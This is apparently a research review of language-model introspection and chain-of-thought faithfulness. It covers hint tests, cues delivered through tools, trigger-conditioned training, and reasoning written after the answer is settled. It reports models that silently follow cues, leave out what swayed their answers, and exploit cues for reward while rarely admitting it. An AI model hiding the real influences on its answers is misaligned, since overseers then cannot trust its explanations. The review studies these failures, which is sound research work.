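Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out the steps. Evans cites 2025 tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which recent models could link two or even three facts this way. There is less evidence on the inductive form. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that start with vowels. They then showed GPT-4o sample replies from one of the chatbots as if it had written them, and asked for its name and how it behaves. It could identify Pangolin but struggled with the other two. Replies full of words starting with vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. It was better at describing the behaviour, but it could have worked that out from the sample replies.

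Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a larger version of Gemma 3 4B. When they trained an adapter on every layer, the model could answer almost none of the questions about the hidden city or function. With an adapter on just one well-chosen layer, it answered questions about 3x + 2 with high accuracy and had some success with the cities. They suspect the smaller adapter helps because it is less likely to overfit, or learn details of the training examples that don't carry over to new questions.

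The best layer for 3x + 2 was layer 2, which fits Atkinson and colleagues' hypothesis that a model's reports draw on its early layers, but the best layer for Tokyo was layer 15. No one appears to have published results on the city or function task for a model released in 2026, so we don't know whether the gaps in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 remain in current models.

### Fine-tuning as a single added vector

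Wang and colleagues then examined what the one-layer adapters were doing. An adapter changes a layer's output by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to it, and this vector could in principle differ for every token. They recorded the vector for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all the similarities were close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding roughly the same vector, or its opposite, whatever the text.

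Next, the researchers replaced the adapter with one fixed vector, called a steering vector. The model could still answer many of the test questions, though less reliably than with the adapter. Vectors that the researchers trained directly worked at least as well as the adapters, except on one task where both failed. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared.

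One proposed explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of a city such as Tokyo, which it uses to answer questions about food, countries and distances. Fine-tuning on distances would only have to connect the city's code name to that representation, and the model could then answer the other questions. This would explain why the model can name the city even though its name never appears in the fine-tuning documents.

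The account is incomplete. For a model trained to choose cautiously, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering", as the account predicts, but also "clarinet". The vectors for cities and functions had no recognisable associations. They also differed from the obvious candidate, the model's usual activations for "London" minus those for the code name. For the functions, repeated training runs produced vectors that were not very similar to one another. Many different vectors can apparently have the same effect, and we don't know how.

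### How little training a report requires

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that lets a model describe a behaviour it has learned. They built on experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues, who had found that models trained to take risky gambles would describe themselves as risk-loving, although the training data never mentioned risk. Bozoukov and colleagues used the simplest possible adapter, called rank-1, on a single layer:

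new output = Wx + s(a · x)b

Here x is the input to the layer and W its original weights. Training adjusts only the vectors a and b, and the scale s is fixed. Since a · x is a single number, the adapter can only add a multiple of b.

Researchers trained models to prefer risky gambles, to write insecure code, and to play a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a secret word without saying it first. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table gives the percentage of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

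| Trained behaviour | Large adapter, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Single trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risky gambles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The smallest adapter did about as well as the large one on the first two behaviours and somewhat worse on the word game, which is more complex.

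Models cannot always report what they learn from a small change, though. In the task where both of their methods failed, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Gemma did so almost perfectly on new examples, but it answered questions about the trigger less accurately than before training. A single vector was enough to produce this behaviour too. Models may be able to report a general tendency such as taking risks because they already have a concept for it, while a link between risk and one arbitrary trigger is new to them. Betley and colleagues had more success with triggers, so this failure may be specific to Gemma or to the training method.

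### Whether these reports show self-knowledge

A model needs no knowledge of itself to state that "City 50337 is Paris", because the statement is about a code name. An outsider with the same documents and a map could also identify the city, probably more reliably. The task shows that a model can state something it learned only indirectly, but it provides no evidence of privileged access.

A model's inference may also be false. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open models on facts about invented people. Some of the people had two linked attributes, such as living in Paris and speaking French, and the rest had only the first. The models learned to supply the missing attribute from as few as four examples of each pairing. They also did this, somewhat less reliably, when the pairing was arbitrary, such as a country and a programming language.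 A model may conclude, for example, that Raul codes in Java because he lives in France. Huang and colleagues argue that the same mechanism produces the true and the false conclusions. If so, a model could state both equally fluently.

The self-report "I prefer risk" is grounded at least in a weak sense, because it depends on the state behind the behaviour. The same vector produces both the risky choices and the description of them. But the model may not be examining its own choices. A vector that makes the idea of risk more prominent could lead it to pick the gamble and also to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. If so, the model might also answer "risk" when asked what a stranger prefers, which would be easy to test.

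Bozoukov and colleagues' other results suggest that each vector is at least specific to its subject. The vector for risky gambles made a model admit to writing insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time, and the vector for insecure code made a model admit to risky gambles even less often. The two sets of vectors also pointed in largely unrelated directions. They conclude that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for each subject, with no general ability to observe themselves.

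Fine-tuning can also make a model's self-reports more accurate by changing its behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models trained to predict their own behaviour became much better at it, but on one test the training also made them behave more like other models. Predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models became more accurate too, so only the improvement in self-prediction beyond that can count as a gain in self-knowledge.

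## Learned preferences that guide choices before they can be reported

A model that has learned to take risky gambles can describe itself correctly in one word, and it has a fair chance of guessing that word. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained models to make choices that followed hidden sets of five numbers, then asked the models to report the numbers.

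### Choosing on behalf of invented characters

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose for 100 characters, each of whom shops for one kind of thing. Macbeth chooses between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differ on the same five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option x with the higher utility:

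U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight on attribute i, xᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the attribute's lowest and highest possible values. Dividing by the range puts dollars and decibels on the same scale, from 0 to 1.

In a later version of the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, Gregor Samsa, the hero of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, chooses between washing machines. This example uses invented numbers for his weights and for two machines:

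| Attribute and range | Weight | Machine A | Machine B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, $300–1,300 | 100 | $500 | $1,100 | 20 | 80 |
| Noise, 40–80 decibels | −60 | 50 | 70 | −15 | −45 |
| Capacity, 5–10 kg | −40 | 9 | 6 | −32 | −8 |
| Spin speed, 800–1,600 rpm | 20 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Cycle length, 30–130 minutes | 10 | 80 | 50 | 5 | 2 |
| Utility | | | | −12 | 34 |

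Most shoppers would want machine A, which is cheaper, quieter and larger. Samsa chooses B, mainly because he likes high prices.

The models trained on 50 such choices per character, 5,000 in all, and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had them make 50 new choices per character, each in its own conversation, and estimated the weights the models had actually learned. They used logistic regression, which finds the weights w that best fit an equation of this kind:

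log [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅

P(A) is the probability of choosing option A, and dᵢ is the difference between the options on attribute i as a fraction of its range. For the noise of the two washing machines, d is 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5.

For the self-reports, the researchers opened a fresh conversation and showed the model two options. They told it to report only how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, and not to state its choice. They averaged ten of these reports for each character.

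A model can't answer this question using common sense, because the weights are random and Samsa is as likely to love noise as hate it. It also can't infer the weights from its earlier choices, because the conversation contains none. But if fine-tuning had left some of a model's common-sense preferences in place, the model could have guessed those. To test this possibility, the researchers asked the original models, without fine-tuning, the same question and compared their answers with the weights the fine-tuned models had learned.

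### How accurate the reports were

The table gives the correlations for both models.

| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choices with the target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports with the fine-tuned model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports with its own choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
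| Reports with choices for new characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports were close to useless, so the fine-tuned models were not just guessing. But with a correlation of 0.5, the reports account for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights. The models had learned the preferences much better than they could report them.

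In a second stage of training, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. They counted the random target weights as correct, rather than the slightly different weights the models had learned, because they worried that the differences came from common sense. If so, a model could have improved just by learning to report common-sense preferences. The resulting correlations were about 0.75, which they consider similar to the best that researchers have found in people.

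The last two rows of the table cover 100 new characters for whom the models had not been trained on any choices. A model had to rely on its existing assumptions about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on reports helped here too, so it did more than teach the models to retrieve weights that the researchers had trained into them. This result is less certain than the others because the weights were no longer random, so common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to use the scale.

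The researchers used characters partly because chatbots often learn in training to deny having preferences. However, a statement about Macbeth's taste in condos may not seem like a self-report. A shorter account of the work, also titled *Self-Interpretability* (2025), reports similar results from later experiments in which the models chose as themselves.

### Accurate choices first, accurate reports later

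Because Plunkett and colleagues could not examine the activations of OpenAI's models, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest reported their preferences better than chance, probably because their choices and reports both followed common sense. Fine-tuning on random preferences soon changed the choices, which eventually correlated with the targets at about 0.9 in every size of model. The reports became less accurate, and only the 32B model began to regain its original accuracy. The 4B and 8B models ended up with negative correlations, meaning they tended to report preferences opposite to those their choices showed, and nobody has explained why.

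The researchers then adjusted the training settings for the 32B model and compared an early saved copy with a later one. The correlation between the model's choices and the target weights rose only from 0.82 to 0.92, while the correlation between its reports and its choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83. Accurate reports can therefore emerge from training on choices alone. The experiment doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers picked the settings from 15 random combinations, partly by how accurate the reports were after 2,000 steps.

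The early copy may have had more information to report than its answers showed. When the researchers let the model reason in writing before it answered, its reports did not collapse early and stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. They ran this test only once and did not investigate the cause. Writing may have let the model turn information from its late layers into text that its early layers could read. The model may also have worked through a few imaginary choices and inferred the weights from them.

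### Where the preferences are stored

Fine-tuning had added a piece of the adapter to each of the 32B model's 64 layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed these pieces one layer after another, once starting from the first layer and once from the last, and recorded when the choices and the reports changed. The changes came five or six layers earlier in the copy with accurate reports than in the other copy, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers as training went on.

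This is the main evidence for their hypothesis that a model can report a preference only if it is stored in an early enough layer. A preference for expensive washing machines that first appeared in a late layer could still change the choice from A to B, but it would come too late to affect the number the model states.

Training only the early layers of Qwen3-14B improved its reports, as expected if where a model learns affects how well it can report. This also made the adapter smaller, which could have explained the improvement, so Atkinson and colleagues trained only the late layers as a comparison. The correlation between reports and choices was then about zero or negative in every version, so a smaller adapter was not enough by itself to improve the reports.

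Experiments on other learned tendencies broadly agree. When Bozoukov and colleagues trained a single layer, reporting worked best with layer 6 for insecure code, layer 16 for the word game and layer 19 for risky gambles, all in the first half of the models they used. Wang and colleagues found that late layers worked poorly for learned functions, but that layers 20 to 30 of Gemma 3 12B, which are middle layers, worked best for risk. How early the layer must be therefore probably depends on the model and the task.

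Models that combine two facts without writing out the steps can run into a similar problem. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found that models usually identify Lennon in their early layers and Ono in later ones. They suspected that models sometimes fail because they take the second step in layers that no longer hold the necessary fact. To test this, they copied activations from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue. In up to 66% of the failed cases, this produced the right answer for at least one pair of layers, so the figure is not the success rate of a fixed method.

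Storing a preference in the right layers may not be enough for a model to report it, however. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained a model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, and it still could not combine two invented facts. A model might likewise store a preference early and fail to report it because nothing connects the preference to the reporting mechanism. Copying activations from later layers to earlier ones, as Biran and colleagues did, would directly test whether location is the problem in the early copy of Qwen3-32B. If location is the only problem, the model's reports should improve.

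Atkinson and colleagues also trained two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, in 15 runs overall. As with Qwen, only the larger model, with 31 billion weights, ever combined good choices with accurate reports. But its reports showed no delay, and either improved along with its choices or stayed poor for the whole run. In the run with accurate reports that they examined, the preferences were again in early layers. The delay may therefore be specific to Qwen3-32B, while the link between early storage and accurate reports has some support in both model families. The researchers cannot yet explain why the preferences move.

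### Comparing the computation behind choices and reports

If a model uses the same stored preferences to choose and to report, the same parts of its adapter should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues turned this idea into a measure that does not depend on what the model reports.

They froze the early and late copies of Qwen3-32B and trained a very small extra adapter on top of each, using the same choices by one new character. They repeated this for many characters and kept the 32 pairs in which both models chose well (at least 0.9) but one reported accurately (above 0.9) and the other did not (below 0.3).

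For each model, the researchers increased the small adapter's strength in steps from zero to full and estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the change in output. They did this separately for choices and reports, producing two lists of scores. The model's attribution similarity is the cosine similarity between these lists. It averaged 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. Layer 38 contributed most to the reports in both groups. It also contributed most to the choices in the models with accurate reports, but layer 49 contributed most to the choices in the others.

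These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts of the adapter that had scored highest on one task and testing the model on the other. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

Scores varied widely among the accurate models (a standard deviation of 0.26), so the measure can separate groups but can't show whether a single model's reports are reliable. A low score is weak evidence in any case. A model could also report accurately but score low because it is right for the wrong reason. Atkinson and colleagues call this correct confabulation.

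Another weakness of the comparison between groups is that every accurate model was built on the copy with more training, and longer training might increase the overlap for reasons unrelated to reporting. The researchers looked for the same relationship within the early copy, whose accuracy varied across its 100 characters. Characters with higher attribution similarity tended to have more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero.

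### Stored facts about oneself

Fine-tuning on Samsa's choices might change how the model chooses washing machines and separately store the fact that Samsa puts a high weight on price. The model could then recite that fact without using any information from the choice itself. Plunkett and colleagues call this "cached self-knowledge" and acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule it out. Singh and colleagues raise the same objection, though they consider Plunkett and colleagues' result the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind.

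In any experiment that trains a model to change a preference and then checks whether its report changes too, the training may alter the report without the report depending on the preference. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, compare this to a person who has read that people judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind. That person may correctly say that they do this too, without having noticed themselves doing it. Such knowledge can fail in an unfamiliar situation, where the person or the model may be deciding in some other way. A report that depends on the actual process is more likely to stay accurate.

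In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) argues that reports of learned tendencies come at least partly from introspection, because Wang and colleagues could make a model both take risks and describe itself as risk-seeking by adding a single vector. But the vector may only have made the idea of risk more prominent, so the evidence is consistent with either explanation.

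Attribution similarity is more informative. If the accurate models had stored a separate fact for their reports, there would be little reason for the same parts of the adapter to matter for both choosing and reporting. The overlap makes a wholly separate fact less likely and suggests that the reports are grounded in the preferences behind the choices. It doesn't show that the model monitors its decisions. A shopper might consult a written list of priorities in the shop and read from it again when asked about them. Both the purchase and the answer would depend on the list, but the shopper would not have observed how they made the purchase.

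The model's reports also don't necessarily reveal more than an outsider could find out. Singh and colleagues point out that anyone who can sample enough of the model's choices can estimate the weights, as the researchers did. The model has privileged access only compared with an observer limited to one conversation.

To distinguish monitoring from retrieval, researchers would need to ask a model about a decision that departs from its usual preferences. For example, they might suppress the influence of price on one choice between washing machines. A model that monitored its decision would then report a lower weight for price, while one that retrieved a stored fact would report the usual weight. The existing experiments could not have detected this difference because they averaged 10 or 24 reports for each character and compared the average with weights estimated from many choices.

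## Explanations that leave out what changed the answer

Researchers can check a model's explanation of a single decision, rather than an average of many reports, by adding a detail to the question that changes the model's answer, then seeing whether the explanation mentions that detail. Nisbett and Wilson did much the same when they asked shoppers whether the position of the stockings had influenced their choice.

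### The hint test

The researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a cue towards a different option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they assume that the cue changed its answer and check whether its explanation, usually its chain of thought, mentions the professor. The result is a rate:

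acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose explanation mentions the cue / all answers that switched to the cued option

In an invented example, a model answers 500 questions twice, once without the cue and once with it. With the cue, it keeps 350 of its answers, changes 30 to an option other than the cued one, and changes 120 to the cued one. The researchers examine only the explanations for those 120. If 48 of them mention the professor, the rate is 40%. Even a candid model might not reach 100%, because models sometimes change their answers for no reason. If 12 of the 120 answers would have switched without the cue, the cue didn't influence them, and the highest rate the researchers could expect is 90%. They can reduce this problem by turning off random sampling, so that the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

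In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the test to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They gave models difficult reasoning tasks and biased the prompts, for instance by arranging the example answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an expert. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their explanations did not mention it.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of cue. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space can't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates a little before they levelled off. When training instead led models to exploit the cues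 for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models from nine families. The 498 questions came from two standard benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought relied on the cue to reach its answer. As a second measure, Young searched the chains of thought for telltale phrases such as "professor believes" and had three other models vote on those that contained none.

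| What the cue tells the model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question mark this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
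| A stolen answer key gives this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth cue moved the target answer to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, so Young left it out of this comparison.

The rate of acknowledgement depends on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. For example, a chain of thought that mentions the professor, then argues for the professor's option on other grounds, would pass the phrase search but could fail Claude's stricter test. Across all the cues, the phrase search gave a rate of 82.6% and Claude's test gave 69.7%.

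By the stricter measure, the models scored from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Size made little difference. Two models of the same size, 32 billion weights, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the newer study used more explicit cues and a more lenient judge, and that the model itself may have changed. A model's rate can therefore differ from one study to another.

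Models acknowledged social pressure less often than they acknowledged cheating, and Young takes this as a real pattern. But the stolen-key cue also included an instruction to use the information, which may have made it more natural to mention. A study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, found an even larger contrast on logic puzzles, where the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

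### Cues that arrive through a tool

In most hint tests, the cue is in the user's message. A model that works as an agent also receives emails, files and search results from software tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the source of a cue affects what models report. The cues concerned the user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative, and one scenario involved a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the preference.

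The researchers tested 15 open-weight models and required more than a passing mention. The chain of thought had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user. They also calculated how often a model followed a cue without stating this:

silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

A low reporting rate matters less in a model that seldom follows the cue. To use invented figures, a model that follows half the cues and says so in 60% of those cases follows a cue without saying so in 20% of all cases. A model that follows only a tenth of the cues and says so in 10% of those cases does this in just 9% of all cases.

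All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool rather than a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Averaged over plain and inferred cues, the difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also silently followed tool cues more often than cues in user messages, by 3 to 21 points. Gema and colleagues could not identify the cause. Tailoring an answer to the user's politics may require little reasoning, so a model may not need to write about it.

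Telling models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between user messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in user messages without saying so. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

### The newest models

Gema and colleagues tested models that included DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, all from 2026, so the omissions are not confined to older open-weight models. Outside researchers can't easily run the same test on closed models because their full chains of thought are not public.

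Researchers also dispute whether the test still works on the strongest models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that the test only works if the cue changes a model's answers, a weakness that disappears as models improve. They point out that Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful. Cues still change many answers from open-weight models. Young's cues changed between 20% and 45% of answers on average, depending on the model, and about half of the answers in Gema and colleagues' study followed the user's preference.

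### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

Researchers can also test explanations without planting anything. Mayne asked models to make a prediction, then to describe a change to the input that would have reversed it. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 at high risk of heart disease, but would rate him at low risk at 110 or below. An answer of 80 would be correct but reveal little about where the threshold lies, while an answer of 125 would be wrong.

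To find the true thresholds, Mayne used three small data sets that contained every possible case. The income set had 1,920 people, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, and each model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The other sets covered house prices and heart disease. The seven models included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When the request did not mention the size of the change, the models nearly always described one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time but overshot by 16% of the possible range for income, 42% for houses and 50% for heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it often proposed the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The models found the smallest effective change only 2.9% of the time.

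When Mayne asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Exact answers rose to 14.9% on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any data set. The low share of exact answers is less surprising than the many changes that did not work, because finding the smallest change is hard. A doctor who relied on a change that did not work might expect a small drop in blood pressure to alter the model's assessment when it would not.

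Mayne reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the model's failed changes failed under every wording, so unstable predictions were not the main cause of the failures. The reasoning models could also compare the sizes of changes almost perfectly. But in 30 chains of thought, a DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own answer, and it often referred to itself as if it were some other system. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

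### Explanations that help predict behaviour

An explanation can be too vague to locate a threshold and still be informative. In their 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues measured whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most came from real records, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. Five other models acted as observers. The score is the share of the observers' possible improvement that the explanation provided:

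gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79% (invented figures), the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The real gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain was then 1.7 to 4.3 points lower, which they interpret as evidence of privileged access. The difference could also arise because the same opinions shape a model's explanations and its answers. A model that treats age as the main risk for heart disease will probably mention age in its explanation and rely on it in the next case, without observing its own decision in either. Comparing models from different families can't rule this out, which Song and colleagues' near-copy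 comparison was designed to do.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. Under its stated principle, the car should have continued both times, so the explanation had apparently left out the pedestrians' sex. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar on the same question. This resembles a failed hint test, except that the influence was already part of the problem.

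### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test fails to distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. They call an explanation faithful if it matches the computation behind the decision, even if it leaves something out. A model's computation involves too many activations for any readable text to describe them all.

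The researchers first confirmed the usual result, with three small models omitting the cue in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then replaced these chains of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so at least some of the chains of thought had affected the answer despite omitting the cue.

They separated the effect of the cue from that of the text by combining parts of different runs. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 0.10 after a plain question and the reasoning it wrote for that question. The researchers keep the plain question but insert the reasoning that the model wrote when it saw the professor's opinion. If the probability of C rises to 0.35, the text alone accounts for an increase of 0.25. This is called the indirect effect. They also do the reverse, adding the professor's opinion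 to the question but keeping the original reasoning. If the probability is then 0.30, the cue has a direct effect of 0.20. (All these probabilities are invented.)

With the professor cue, the indirect effect was significant for all three models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore influenced the answers, even though it did not mention the professor. With a cue in data tags, which states the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger.

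*Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint adds a slight bias that builds up through the reasoning, mostly without being mentioned. Each step might then look reasonable, and the hint might not decide the answer at any single moment. But readers still couldn't learn from the reasoning that the model would have argued for another option if the professor hadn't been mentioned, which they need to know to judge whether it defers to authority. Zaman and Srivastava's evidence that the reasoning can affect the answer doesn't make this omission harmless.

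Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They had models write many explanations for the same question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the cue. With 16 explanations, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% for the professor cue, which they take as a sign that single explanations are merely incomplete. But this chance rises with the number of explanations even if a model mentions the cue only occasionally. If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 will do so 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), while a user who reads only one will still see no mention 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge this concern, but reply that if mentions were purely random, the rate would have risen similarly for every cue. The small models' rates hardly rose for the other two cues, but that could just mean that the models almost never mentioned those cues.

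### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

The indirect effect shows that a chain of thought can influence an answer, but much of the text may come too late to do so. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on models' activations just before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shifting the activations in the direction a probe had identified often reversed the answer, so the early leaning helped produce the original answer.

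How early a model settles on an answer depends partly on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in three ways as they reasoned. A probe predicted the final answer from the activations, the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and a second model judged whether the text so far had reached a conclusion. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could find a conclusion. On the harder GPQA questions, all three improved together in DeepSeek-R1. A measure of mismatch, which is 0 when the probe and the second model improve at the same pace, was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

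In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence in a model's chain of thought at which its answer becomes stable. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from what remained. Typically, one sentence produced a sudden jump in confidence, after which the answer no longer changed. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. They used only problems where reasoning had improved the model's answer, so the figures exclude cases where it could have answered correctly straight away.

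Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, the model kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after the jump. They conclude that the later text has little or no influence. But changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, which suggests that this conclusion is somewhat too strong. The later checks might also have mattered if the earlier reasoning had contained a mistake.

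A model can give the right reasons for a decision after making it, but it may also state a rule that contradicts its answer, as Llama did on the number lists. Late reasoning can also misrepresent the model's uncertainty. After the jump, gpt-oss-20b often wrote as if it were still checking an open question. Some expressed doubts are real, though, since Boppana and colleagues found that models reconsidered or changed direction almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in confidence.

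### Unnoticed, left out or denied

A model may leave a cue out of its explanation because it never registered the cue in a form it could report. It may also register the cue and omit it, or give a false account even when asked what happened. The hint test records all three cases as the same failure.

A cue's effect on the answer doesn't show that the model noticed the cue in this sense. Gema and colleagues therefore showed 11 of their models the cues alone and asked which preference each cue indicated. All 11 were right more than 80% of the time. The models also stated their decision less often for inferred preferences than for plain ones, even when they rated both cues as about equally clear. So the models could usually understand the cues, but they may not have done so while answering the original question.

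Activations provide more direct evidence. Zaman and Srivastava converted intermediate activations into their highest-scoring words, and found words related to the professor at points where the written reasoning did not mention the professor. These words often appeared near the word "answer" or a turn such as "however". At least in the examples they selected, the model therefore still represented the cue as it wrote. But as with the carries in addition, researchers may be able to find information that the model cannot report.

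The best evidence that models notice cues but leave them out of their answers comes from comparing their chains of thought with their final answers. Young used a keyword search and found the cue mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. The search is crude and would count a mention that dismissed the cue. Final answers are usually short, and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Even so, a user who sees only the answer would miss information that the model had just written down.

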